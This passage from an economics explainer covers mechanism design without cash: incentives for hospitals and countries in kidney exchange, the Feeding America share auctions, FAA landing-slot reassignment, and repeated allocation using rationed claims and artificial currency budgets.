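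The comparison is limited because the column for holding back assumes that every hospital hides as many pairs as it can match itself. This is not an equilibrium, so strategic hospitals would reach a different outcome. The gap between the columns also closes as hospitals grow. With four hospitals of 150 pairs each, both columns come to about 283 patients.

Ashlagi and colleagues also tried dropping the two sides and keeping only the requirement to maximise internal swaps. Hospitals can occasionally gain by cheating under this rule, as in the ten-pair line. With ten hospitals of 20 pairs, a given hospital would gain by holding back pairs in 12 per cent of pools, compared with 51 per cent when the coordinator simply maximises transplants. If every hospital is honest, the rule reaches 96 per cent of the best total, about 4 per cent more than when hospitals hold back. For a coordinator with many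 small hospitals, a rule that rarely rewards cheating may therefore save more patients than one that never does.

### Why large pools make it easier

Hospitals will not enrol all their pairs unless they can expect at least as many transplants as they could manage alone. With two-way swaps, the coordinator can promise this without reducing the total number of transplants. Each hospital's internal swaps use only its own pairs, so they can all take place together. Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2025), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, point out that if a set of patients can all get kidneys at once, at least one of the largest possible exchanges includes them all.

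This is weaker than truthfulness, because a hospital can enrol most of its pairs and hide a few. In the seven-pair line, neither hospital could treat more than two patients alone. Both can do at least as well in an exchange that treats six, but one of them would still gain by hiding two pairs.

With longer cycles, even the weaker promise can reduce the number of transplants. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (Colley, Manlove and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four pairs. One hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other. One of these can also form a three-way cycle with two pairs from another hospital. The cycle gives three transplants, but the first hospital gets only one of them, and it could have had two on its own. Keeping the promise therefore reduces the total from three to two.

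Ashlagi and Roth proved that such losses become small in almost every large pool, although the worst case remains very bad. For each hospital, their rule picks a largest set of patients the hospital could treat internally and guarantees them all a kidney, though not necessarily from a donor at the same hospital. This is more flexible than Mix-and-Match, which requires the internal swaps themselves. In a large pool, the coordinator has so many ways to match these patients that it can nearly always find one that barely changes the total number of transplants.

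One mechanism discourages partial hiding with a bonus, much like a frequent-flyer programme. The coordinator uses the known frequencies of blood and tissue types to decide which other pairs get an extra chance of a match, so that a hospital gains almost nothing by keeping its easy pairs. Honest reporting is then close to a hospital's best strategy on average, if the other hospitals are honest too. Unlike Mix-and-Match, the rule can fail if a hospital knows which patients the others have, and it depends on the coordinator having accurate statistics.

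The theorem assumes many hospitals, none of them too big. When Ashlagi and Roth wrote, 54 hospitals were active in the largest private American programme, and even the big centres entered only a few pairs a month. Panos Toulis and David Parkes reached similar conclusions for a fixed number of hospitals that each become very large.

### Hospitals that leave together

A hospital that would not leave an exchange by itself might still leave with others. An exchange is in the *weak core* if no group of hospitals could withdraw together and each have more of its own patients treated. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (Csáji and Nguyen, 2026) studies when such an exchange exists.

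With three hospitals, there may be no way to match the pooled patient-donor pairs that keeps every hospital in the pool. Suppose each hospital alone would leave three of its own patients without a kidney, any two together would leave two in total, and all three together would leave five. However the three hospitals match their pooled pairs, the two that do worst have at least four patients left out between them. Those two could cut that number to two by withdrawing together, so they leave.

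One altruistic donor solves the problem by reducing the number of patients left out to four, and the coordinator can divide them so that one hospital has two and the others have one each. Two hospitals could then gain by leaving only if they left out at most one patient between them, which they cannot do. The donor serves the same purpose as the outside subsidy that makes trade efficient in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, since a donor brings a kidney without adding a patient who needs one. The donor has to register with the common programme, because a hospital that recruited its own donors could take them along when it left.

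In specially constructed pools, the number of donors needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and one example requires at least one donor for roughly every 18 pairs. In pools with random compatibility, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For two-way swaps, Csáji and Nguyen's proof starts with a stable exchange that allows fractions of swaps, so a pair can be half in one and half in another. Such an exchange always exists. When the coordinator replaces the fractions with whole swaps, it has to leave a patient out only in rings with an odd number of pairs. If a pair in one odd ring can swap with a pair in another, everyone in both rings can get a kidney. The coordinator therefore needs at most one donor per ring in the largest collection of odd rings with no possible swaps between them, and random pools are very unlikely to contain large collections of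 this kind. A different argument gives the same growth for longer cycles of limited length.

Csáji and Nguyen then simulated 1,440 markets, with 100 to 500 pairs divided among 5 to 30 organisations of different sizes. In 1,439 of them, they found an exchange in the weak core that achieved the maximum number of transplants without any extra donors. In the remaining market, one or two extra donors were enough.

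Programmes usually maximise the number of transplants and then apply further priorities in order, without looking for stable exchanges. Csáji and Nguyen tested a typical list, which favours short cycles, then donors and patients with the same blood type, then hard-to-match patients. The exchange selected this way gave some group a reason to leave in 71 of the 1,440 markets, and in up to 35 per cent of markets in some settings. These cases were concentrated in small pools divided among many organisations and large pools divided among few. In 12 of the 71 markets, they found a stable exchange that did just as well on every priority. In the other 59, they added randomly generated donors until they found a stable exchange, and never needed more than three donors. Their search can miss stable exchanges, so some of these markets may not have needed an added donor.

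The United States has 300 to 400 altruistic donors a year, so a reserve of this size seems feasible. Protecting against groups in which some members only break even takes more donors. Even under the most favourable order of arrival that Csáji and Nguyen tested, some markets needed seven donors for this.

Core stability does not stop hospitals from hiding pairs. In the seven-pair line, every exchange that treats six patients is in the weak core, yet whichever is chosen, one hospital can do better by reporting fewer pairs. The simulations assume that the coordinator knows every pair, so they test whether hospitals will stay in the programme but not which pairs they will report.

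### Exchange between countries

Some national programmes now cooperate, but countries are tempted to hold back pairs, much as hospitals are. The Nordic countries merge their patients into a single pool. Italy, Portugal and Spain run their national programmes first and pool only the pairs left over. This protects each country, but it has the same drawback as hospitals matching their easy pairs internally. Barkel and colleagues cite simulations of the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands, published in 2024, in which closer cooperation led to more transplants.

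Several of these methods work best for partnerships between a few large programmes. Mix-and-Match did best with two large participants. For two-way swaps, Csáji and colleagues show that with a fixed number of countries, a computer can efficiently find an exchange in the weak core or establish that there is none. If the core is not empty, it contains an exchange with the maximum number of transplants, so requiring stability does not reduce that number. With many small hospitals, checking whether an exchange is in the core is intractable in the worst case, even if no hospital has more than three pairs.

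Countries can also lie about what they are able to do. A long international cycle may require a country to carry out several transplants in a row, or may enter the country more than once. Colley and colleagues let each country set limits on both, and only the country itself can judge what those limits should be.

| | Country 1's transplants | Country 2's transplants | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle C | 4 | 2 | Four pairs in country 1, then two in country 2 |
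| Cycle D | 3 | 3 | Alternates between the countries |

Country 1 can rule out cycle D by claiming that a cycle may enter it only once. Country 2 can rule out cycle C by claiming that it cannot carry out two transplants in a row. If a rule always arranges an exchange when one is possible, at least one of the countries gains by lying. If the rule ever chooses D, country 1 gets fewer than four transplants on average but can get four by lying. If the rule always chooses C, country 2 gets two transplants but can get three by lying.

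Colley and colleagues propose a truthful rule that sometimes arranges less than it could.

1. The coordinator maximises transplants within each country and sets those pairs aside.
2. It lists all the international cycles among the remaining pairs, up to an agreed length, and ignores the countries' individual limits.
3. It goes through the list in random order and selects every cycle that does not overlap with one it has already selected.
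4. It cancels any selected cycle that breaks a country's limits. Where possible, it replaces the cycle with a shorter one among the same pairs that respects the limits and enters each country at most once.

In the example, the coordinator selects each cycle half the time, so country 1's expected number of transplants is 3.5. If country 1 falsely rules out cycle D, its expected number falls to 2, because the coordinator still selects D half the time and then cancels it. Understating a limit makes the coordinator cancel cycles without making room for better ones.

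In the worst case, this rule achieves far fewer transplants than possible, and the loss grows as cycles get longer and overlap more. Colley and colleagues show that any rule with the same guarantees has this problem. To test the rule in more typical conditions, they simulated three countries of equal size with 300 pairs in total. The rule produced 72 per cent of the transplants that a fully merged pool could achieve with honest reports. Running the national programmes first and then maximising over the remaining pairs produced 79 per cent, but this method rewards lying about limits. The truthful rule produced 84 per cent more transplants than no cooperation.

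The guarantee covers only lies about the two limits on international cycles, not lies about pairs or about the longest cycle a country can carry out at home. In one example, a country that can carry out national cycles of four pairs claims a limit of three. The lie raises the number of its patients who get a kidney from five to all six, but lowers the total for both countries from eight to seven. Colley and colleagues expect such lies to be rare, because national limits are usually public.

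## Rewarding contributions without cash

Mix-and-Match makes it safe for hospitals to report all their pairs, but it rules out some transplants to do so. A coordinator that deals with the same owners for years can instead reward their contributions without using money. Kidney exchange platforms can reward hospitals with transplants. A network of American food banks uses a currency that buys only food, and the US aviation regulator compensates airlines that give up landing slots with other slots.

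### What a hospital gets for enrolling a pair

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, examined every kidney exchange transplant in the United States from 2008 to late 2014, along with the records of the three largest platforms. Hospitals arranged 62 per cent of these transplants among their own patients and donors, without using any of these platforms.

Many of the internal exchanges inside hospitals wasted scarce kidneys. Patients with blood type O can accept kidneys only from O donors, while O donors can give to patients of any blood type. In the internal exchanges, 22.8 per cent of O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent on the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform. Such a transplant can make sense if the patient's immune system would reject a kidney from nearly any other donor, but this was true of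 almost none of the patients in the internal exchanges.

To see how many transplants are lost when an O kidney is wasted, suppose O and A are the only blood types. Call a pair A–O if the patient is type A and the donor is type O. (Such a pair needs an exchange only if the patient's tissue type rules out the donor.) O–A pairs are more common than A–O pairs. In a large pool, each new pair then adds the following number of transplants, which economists call its *marginal product*.

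- An A–O pair adds two, because it can swap with an O–A pair that would otherwise go without.
- An A–A or O–O pair adds one, because it can swap with another pair of the same kind.
- An O–A pair adds none, because more of these pairs are already waiting than the A–O pairs can serve.

Platforms do not reward hospitals on this basis. Their software maximizes the number of transplants, with some extra weight for hard-to-match patients, and ignores which hospital enrolled whom. A hospital's reward for enrolling a pair is therefore the chance that the pair's own patient receives a kidney. For an A–O pair that chance is about 0.8, so a hospital with two such pairs can expect 1.6 transplants if it enrols them and two if it swaps them internally. In the simple model, the platform could use the two pairs to arrange four transplants. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the real number at just under three,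 which is still more than the two from an internal swap.

### Paying hospitals in transplants

One proposal is for kidney exchange platforms to reward hospitals with the marginal product of each patient–donor pair they enrol. A hospital would then enrol a pair whenever the platform could produce more transplants with it than the hospital could. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also rewards participants for their marginal contribution, and it often leaves the coordinator with a deficit.

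A kidney platform avoids the deficit if it is large enough that doubling the pool doubles the number of transplants. The marginal products of all the pairs and donors then add up to exactly the number of transplants the platform arranges. In a small pool, doubling the number of pairs more than doubles the transplants, so the marginal products add up to more transplants than the platform can arrange. The platform then has to set rewards somewhat below marginal products, and Agarwal and colleagues show that it should reduce them most for the types of pair that hospitals would enrol anyway.

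The National Kidney Registry is large enough. Agarwal and colleagues simulated its operations day by day, using its records of who enrolled and left, and found that it arranges 0.51 transplants per donor. A platform half its size would arrange 0.46, and one twice its size 0.55. They then slightly changed the arrival rate of each type of pair and counted the extra transplants, which gave the figures below.

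| Enrolled by the hospital | Chance of a match | Marginal product | Points earned at the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donor, type O | 0.93 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Altruistic donor, other type | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Pair: patient not O, donor O* | 0.82 | 1.24 | 0.52 |
| Pair: both O* | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Pair: patient O, donor not O | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| Patient without a donor | 0.22 | about 0 | −1.13 |

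*Leaving out patients whose immune systems would reject about nine in ten donors or more.

The last column converts the marginal products into points. The platform awards points at the transplant rather than at enrolment, because hospitals could otherwise earn points by enrolling pairs with no real prospect of a match. It divides the marginal product by the chance of a match to make up for the pairs that never get one, and deducts one point for every kidney that a hospital's own patient receives. For a pair whose donor is type O and whose patient is not, the hospital earns 1.24 ÷ 0.82 − 1, or about half a point.

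Suppose a hospital enrols two such pairs and both find a match. Its two patients get kidneys and it earns 1.04 points, enough to cover the 0.91 points for an O patient whose donor has another blood type. The hospital therefore treats three patients instead of the two it could have treated alone. Allowing for the chance that a pair finds no match, it can expect about 2.5 transplants. The platform can reward hospitals this way because it always has more of these O patients than it can serve, so it can choose whose patient to treat next without reducing the total number of transplants.

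When Agarwal and colleagues wrote, platforms rewarded hospitals' contributions only in part. Most gave a hospital that enrolled an altruistic donor a kidney for one of its patients without a donor. After 2014 the National Kidney Registry began experimenting with wider rewards for easy-to-match pairs, but as far as Agarwal and colleagues knew, it did not base these on marginal products. Chen Hajaj and colleagues had proposed in 2015 to credit hospitals for the number of pairs they enrol, whatever the type. Under such a rule, a hospital gets the same credit for an O donor with a non-O patient as for a non-O donor with an O patient, although their marginal products in the table are 1.24 and 0.02.

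A points scheme needs a limit on how many points a hospital can owe. A loose limit gives hospitals little reason to contribute, while a tight one can block useful transplants. Agarwal and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019) shows that a competing platform that wants to maximise its own number of transplants will not reward hospitals according to the marginal product of the pairs they submit. It will give too many points for productive pairs that hospitals could easily take elsewhere and too few for the rest. This distortion disappears only if hospitals are quick to switch platforms.

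### Why points are not enough

Reforms could raise the number of transplants by an estimated 30 to 63 per cent. A typical hospital that arranges its own exchanges has about nine donors a year, and a platform of that size produces only 0.16 transplants per donor. If every exchange were as efficient as those on the National Kidney Registry, the country would have about 500 more transplants a year, on top of roughly 800. That estimate assumes that hospitals have the same mix of patients as the registry and that hospitals arranging internal exchanges have no access to a platform. Under the most cautious assumptions, the gain is about 240.

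Better rewards would deliver only part of this. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that they would add 55 to 120 transplants a year, even if hospitals responded strongly. The rest of the loss comes from the cost of taking part. Small hospitals are the least likely to find a match internally, yet they are also the least likely to join the registry, which suggests that fees, tests and paperwork put them off. A transplant is worth about $1.1 million to society, mostly in longer and healthier life, but it brings a hospital only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, and less in profit. If a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and enrolling a pair costs it $10,000, the expense equals the value of a fifth of a transplant. For the hospital with two pairs, this cuts the benefit of enrolling both from 2.5 transplants to 2.1, barely more than the two it could arrange itself.

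Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that Medicare and private insurers subsidise participation as well. Governments can also make participation compulsory, as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada do, but banning internal exchanges can backfire. Suppose a hospital values each transplant at $50,000 and could match 30 per cent of its pairs internally, while the platform could match 50 per cent. The hospital enrols its pairs voluntarily if the cost is below $10,000 per pair. Under a ban, it has no internal matches to give up, so it enrols them if the cost is below $25,000. Above that, it stops arranging exchanges, and patients it would otherwise have treated go without transplants.

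### Credits between countries

Countries that merge their pools can use similar credit systems, and researchers have proposed several. Before each round of matching, the coordinator sets a target number of transplants for each country, based on what the country adds to the joint pool. It then looks among the largest possible exchanges for one that comes close to the targets, and carries any difference over to the next round.

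Suppose country 1 could arrange 10 transplants alone, country 2 could arrange 4, and together they could arrange 20. The Shapley value splits the six extra transplants equally, so the targets are 13 and 7. If the exchange closest to these targets gives them 12 and 8, country 1 starts the next round with a credit of one and country 2 with a debt of one.

Hiding pairs does not help a country whose credits are eventually honoured. If country 1 hides two pairs that can swap with each other, the 10 and the 20 each fall by at least two. Its target then falls to 11 or less, and the hidden swap brings it back to at most 13.

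A country can use its credit only if later rounds offer a choice between largest exchanges that divide the transplants differently. If every largest exchange in every round gives the countries 12 and 8 transplants, country 1's credit grows but never gets it an extra transplant. The coordinator must then either arrange fewer transplants in total to honor the credit or leave it unused.

### Food banks that bid with shares

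The charity Feeding America distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to some 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue that Feeding America used until 2005. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to the poverty in its area. The charity offered each truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to answer. If it refused, the load still counted as food received.

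The queue divided the food fairly by weight, but Feeding America did not know what each food bank needed. About three quarters of the food banks' supply came from other donors, and Feeding America had no record of it. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Selling the food would have revealed who wanted what, but would also have favoured food banks in wealthy areas that are good at raising funds.

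A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and economists, including Prendergast, replaced the queue with the *Choice System*, which works as follows.

1. Each food bank receives a budget of *shares* in proportion to need in its area. Shares buy nothing except food and other goods in the scheme.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads. The highest bidder for each load wins it and pays its bid.
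3. At midnight, the charity hands out the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again in proportion to need.
4. A food bank can also auction food of its own, and it keeps the shares that the winner pays.

Suppose the network has only three members, A, B and C, with 10,000 shares between them. A manufacturer has donated a load of cereal, and C has a load of potatoes it does not need. A wins the cereal for 1,500 shares and B wins the potatoes for 300.

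| | Part of total need | Shares at the start | Auctions | Midnight | Shares at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5,000 | −1,500 | +750 | 4,250 |
| B | 30% | 3,000 | −300 | +450 | 3,150 |
| C | 20% | 2,000 | +300 | +300 | 2,600 |

C can use its extra shares to bid for the next load of cereal. If it had given its potatoes to the common pool, the 300 shares would have gone to all members in proportion to need, and C would have received 60. In a network of 200 food banks, a typical member would get back one or two shares. Food banks also have no reason to hide their stocks, because their budgets depend on local poverty, not on what is in their warehouses.

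Some loads are worth less than the cost of collecting them. For most of these, food banks may bid a negative number, down to −2,000, and the winner receives shares for taking the load. This lets the charity clear a donor's warehouse without pressuring anyone.

### What the shares changed

The auctions revealed large differences in what food banks wanted. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mainly because local donors already gave food banks so much produce. Under the queue, the average food bank would have received 1.91 million pounds of cheaper food and 0.57 million pounds of more expensive food a year. Under the Choice System, food banks that favoured cheaper food received 66 per cent more of it than that average, and 10 per cent more of the expensive food. They could afford both because better-supplied food banks left many shares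 unspent, which kept prices down.

Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year in transport. Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses a model to infer each food bank's unseen stocks from its bids between 2014 and 2017. It estimates that replacing the queue had the same benefit as a 32.7 per cent increase in the quantity of food, and that 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off. About half of the gain came from offering many loads at once, so that food banks could compare them, and about a third from letting them show how much they wanted each one.

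These gains come mostly from choice, and much less from rewarding food banks for contributing food. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but food banks' own offerings added only about 12 million pounds a year between 2005 and 2012. This food was better than average and sold for 50 per cent more, but it made up only 4.5 per cent of lots in Altmann's data, and the food banks that relied most on the scheme almost never sold anything. Altmann attributes this to taxes and extra transport costs. Another likely reason is that the food banks with the most to spare have the least use for shares. Some never spend theirs, and the charity stops issuing new ones to any food bank that has saved up 200,000.

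Several directors on the committee feared that an auction would hurt small food banks, so the rules include some protection for them.

- The charity lists every load at least two hours before bidding closes, and bids are sealed. A large food bank gains nothing by paying someone to watch the auction and outbid others at the last moment.
- Food banks with below-median need, which tend to be small, can borrow shares without interest. They repay the loan from at least half of what they receive each night. By 2008 to 2011, about 11 per cent of winning bids used credit.
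- Food banks that cannot use a whole truckload can bid together and split it. Few do so, but the five that do it most make half of their winning bids this way.
- A food bank can appeal to a fairness committee for more shares. Up to the time of Prendergast's 2017 account, none had ever done so.

Small food banks received 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones. Twenty years after it began, the scheme still ran auctions twice a day (Marketplace, *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food*, 2025), and small food banks could still borrow (KRPS, *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks*, 2025).

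Prendergast gives two reasons why a private currency works here, although organisations rarely use one. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that misses a load today will soon see another. The food banks also expect to keep taking part indefinitely, which makes it worth saving shares. Neither condition holds for a one-off redistribution, where shares left over at the end would be worthless.

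### Why airlines kept quiet about delays

When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an American airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a *ground delay programme*. It holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. Airlines often learn afterwards that a flight will be delayed further, or they cancel it. Another plane can use the slot only if the airline reports the change in time.

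The FAA's old rules discouraged airlines from reporting delays, as Schummer and Vohra (2013) explain in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*. The agency ranked flights by the arrival times airlines said they could make. Suppose an airport normally lands one plane a minute, but from 9:00 it can land only one every two minutes. A flight due at 10:00 is 60th in line and lands at 11:00. If a mechanical fault delays the flight by an hour, it can still make that slot. But if the airline reported the fault, the FAA would rank the flight with those due at 11:00, about 120th in line, and it would land at 13:00. Airlines called this the double penalty and stopped reporting delays.

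In the late 1990s, the FAA switched to *rationing by schedule*, which assigns the reduced number of slots in the order of the original timetable. A flight no longer loses its place when its airline reports a delay. An airline that cancels a flight also keeps the slot and may use it for another of its own flights.

That still leaves slots that the owner cannot fill. A 1996 memo at the US Department of Transportation raised the concern that airlines would leave these slots unused or invent flights to occupy them. Cash payments for slots might solve the problem, but airlines have resisted them. Payments would require airlines to reveal what a slot is worth to them, might price out flights to small towns, and could lead airlines to hold on to slots in the hope of selling them.

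### How Compression pays for a released slot

Since 1998, the FAA has used a procedure called *Compression* to fill the gaps, typically running it about once an hour.

1. The coordinator takes the earliest vacant slot.
2. If the airline that owns it has a later flight that could use it, the earliest of these moves into the slot.
3. Otherwise, the earliest later flight of any airline that could use it moves in.
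4. The owner of the vacant slot receives the slot that this flight has left. The coordinator returns to step 2 with that slot, and moves on to the next vacant slot when nobody can use it.

Schummer and Vohra give an example with three airlines and five slots.

| Slot | Owner | Flight in the slot | Earliest slot the flight could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | |
| 2 | B | none | |
| 3 | C | C's flight | 1 |
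| 4 | B | B's flight | 1 |
| 5 | A | A's flight | 2 |

A's flight cannot reach the airport in time for slot 1, so C's flight moves there from slot 3. A receives slot 3 in return and moves its flight there from slot 5. B's flight then moves from slot 4 to B's own vacant slot 2. All three flights land two slots earlier.

If A had kept slot 1 by pretending that a flight would use it, B's flight would have moved to slot 2, and A's flight would have moved only as far as slot 4. Releasing the slot therefore moves A's flight up one more place.

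Schummer and Vohra proved that no airline can gain under Compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. If an airline claims a flight cannot use a slot when it can, the flight ends up with a later one. If the airline claims a flight can use a slot when it cannot, the flight may be given a slot it will miss. Schummer and Vohra count an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. Their proof therefore does not rule out a lie that delays a small plane so that a full one lands earlier.

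Compression can still leave airlines with less than they could get by trading among themselves. In the example, A could give slot 1 to B in exchange for slot 2. B's flight would then land in slot 1 instead of slot 2, and A's in slot 2 instead of slot 3. The result of Compression is therefore outside the weak core. Airlines cannot leave and run their own airport, but the FAA gives them the right to trade slots in pairs. The process is so cumbersome that they often miss such trades. Schummer and Vohra therefore argue that the reassignment itself should give airlines the gains they could get from these trades.

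Their alternative, *TradeCycle*, adapts top trading cycles. Each flight points to the earliest remaining slot it could use. An occupied slot points to the flight occupying it, and a vacant slot points to its owner's earliest remaining flight, or to another airline's flight if the owner has none left. Here A's flight points to B's slot 2, slot 2 to B's flight, B's flight to A's slot 1, and slot 1 back to A's flight. A and B swap, and C stays in slot 3. Schummer and Vohra proved that TradeCycle's result is in the weak core and that airlines cannot gain by misreporting arrival times.

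### When it pays to keep an empty slot

Neither procedure always rewards an airline for giving up a slot. Schummer and Vohra's example for Compression has seven.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A | B | A | C | B | A | B |
| Earliest slot its flight could use | empty | empty | empty | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If A releases both its empty slots, only B's flight in slot 7 can use slot 1. A gets slot 7 in return, which is useless to it. C's flight then moves to slot 2, B's other flight moves to slot 4, and A's flight moves from slot 6 to slot 5.

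If A holds on to slot 1, B's last flight moves to slot 2 instead. C's flight then needs A's slot 3, and A gets slot 4 in return for its own flight. By blocking a slot it cannot use, A lands one place earlier than it would have, while C's flight and both of B's land one place later.

TradeCycle has the same weakness in an example with eight slots. Schummer and Vohra conjecture that no procedure can both always give core outcomes and never reward an airline for keeping an empty slot. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* suggests the practical risk is small, because the airline would gain only briefly and would probably be caught and punished.

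James Schummer and Azar Abizada later designed rules without this weakness in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*. Under any of these rules, when an airline cancels a flight, every remaining flight gets a slot at least as early as it would have had otherwise. This includes the airline's own flights, so it cannot get any of them an earlier slot by hiding the cancellation.

### Matching the reward to the contribution

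Owners have reason to contribute when their reward keeps pace with the benefit to others. Hospitals withhold their most useful pairs because the platform gives them 0.82 of a transplant for a pair that adds 1.24 transplants. In the seven-slot example, A's slot 1 lets another flight land six places earlier, but A gets a slot it cannot use. Auctions match rewards to benefits better, since the winning bid for a load of surplus potatoes roughly measures what the potatoes are worth to someone else.

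The reward must also be useful to the owner. Transplants are useful to almost any hospital, because nearly all have patients who are hard to match. Shares are worth little to a food bank whose warehouse is full, though it is the one most likely to have food to offer. An airline with no more flights to land that day gains nothing from an earlier slot, even if its cancellation helps many other planes. Cash would work in all these cases because the owner could spend it elsewhere.

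## Repeated allocation: artificial currency, promised shares and audits

The food banks' shares have value only because there will be more food to bid for later. Any coordinator who deals with the same participants for long enough can replace payments in the same way, by lowering a participant's future priority each time they claim the resource.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a microscope that only one of them can use each week. Each is busy in half of all weeks, independently at random, and only that person knows which. The microscope is worth 3 to someone who is busy and 1 to someone who is not. With payments, a Vickrey auction would always give it to a busy person if there is one, for an average value of 2.5 a week. In a single week without payments, both would claim to be busy, and the coordinator could do no better than toss a coin, for an average of 2. Repeating the allocation over many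 weeks can recover most of the difference without payments.

### Rationing claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed to ration what people may claim.

1. The coordinator works out how often each participant should have each value, given the known probabilities.
2. Participants report a value for every round, and must use each value exactly that often.
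3. The coordinator treats the reports as true and allocates each round accordingly.

Over ten weeks, Ana and Ben must each claim to be busy in exactly five. If only one of them claims to be busy in a given week, that person gets the microscope. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. Claiming to be busy raises Ana's chance of getting the microscope from one half to one if Ben claims to be quiet, and from zero to one half if he claims to be busy. Either way, her chance rises by one half, so she should use her five claims in the weeks when she needs the microscope most.

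She therefore lies only when she has to. If she is busy in seven weeks, she must describe two of them as quiet. On average, each person makes 1.23 false reports in ten weeks. The expected total is 23.8, compared with 25 under payments and 20 with coin tosses. Over 100 weeks, 4 reports in 100 are false, and the total is 246 out of 250.

In general, the share of false reports shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of rounds. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as *K* grows, the benefits in every equilibrium approach those of the coordinator's intended rule if that rule is Pareto efficient on average, before anyone learns their values. If Ana could gain by swapping her reports for two rounds, a rule that made the same swap would help her without hurting anyone else, so the original rule would not have been efficient. With three or more participants, some could coordinate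 their reports against another. The coordinator therefore checks whether a group's reports depend suspiciously on someone else's, and replaces them with random ones if they do.

Linking even two decisions helps. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) consider two people who vote on two proposals and care either strongly or weakly about each. Requiring each person to name one proposal as the more important halves the chance of a wrong decision compared with separate votes.

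*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one detail. When there are more than two possible types, people may lie more often than the ration forces them to. Suppose Ana must report types A, B and C once each, and her true types in three rounds are A, A and B. She could report A, C and B, which contains one lie. But if being treated as C when she is really A is very bad for her, she will prefer to report A, B and C, which contains two. The number of lies can exceed the forced number by a factor of at most the number of types minus one, so the share of lies still shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. With two types, as in the microscope example, the original bound holds.

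The coordinator needs to know how often each value occurs. If Ana were busy in 80 per cent of weeks and the coordinator believed she was busy in only half, she would have to misreport in about three weeks out of ten, however long the scheme ran.

### Budgets of artificial currency

Credits let participants decide how often to claim priority. In *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021) give two general methods for turning any one-off mechanism with payments into a repeated mechanism with credits.

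1. The coordinator calculates how much each participant would pay on average, over all the rounds, if there were real payments and everyone were honest. It gives them a budget of that many credits.
2. In each round, it runs the mechanism on the participants' reports and charges them in credits.
3. Once a participant's balance is too low to cover the largest possible charge, it treats all their later reports as zero.

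Under Vickrey's auction, an honest Ana spends 3 credits when both are busy and she wins the toss, and 1 credit when she wins while Ben is quiet. She spends 0.75 credits a week on average, so her budget for 1,000 weeks is 750 credits. Her expected benefit over that period is 1,250. If she always claims to be busy, she spends 1.25 credits a week on average and runs out after about 600 weeks, with a benefit of about 900.

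On average, no other bidding strategy within the budget does better than honest bidding. In Vickrey's auction, honest bidding maximises the value of what a bidder wins minus what they pay, so another strategy could win more value only by spending more. The budget equals what an honest bidder spends on average, which leaves nothing extra to spend. The loss arises because an honest participant may, by chance, run out of credits early or end with some left over.

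Gorokh and colleagues proved that the welfare loss and the possible gain from lying both approach zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) reports that the average loss per round falls in proportion to 1/*T* when there are finitely many possible values. Honesty is only approximately optimal, though, since a lie may still gain up to about √(log *T*/*T*) per round. The coordinator needs the distribution of each participant's values to set the budgets, although Gorokh and colleagues found that random samples are enough and that using them roughly doubles the computation. They also proved in *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* that the gains from dishonest bidding vanish in an auction where losers also pay their bids.

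*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) uses the same approach for goods that several people can enjoy at once. Each time the coordinator provides such a good, the charges remove at least one credit from circulation, so the initial number of credits limits how many times the coordinator can provide one.

Credits can also work in a one-off allocation if there are several items. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), buyers divide a budget of credits among the items, and the coordinator holds a lottery based on those divisions. Buyers trade off one item against another instead of today against tomorrow. The scheme guarantees that their total benefit is at least a constant fraction of the benchmark.

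### What a participant can secure alone

These results assume that the others behave as expected. Other papers study how much benefit Ana can secure whatever Ben does. The usual benchmark is her *ideal utility*, the benefit she would get if she could choose the best rounds for herself, up to her fair share. With a fair share of one half, she would take the microscope in all her busy weeks, for an average benefit of 1.5 a week. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, shows that each participant can secure half of their ideal utility, which is 0.75 a week for Ana, without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

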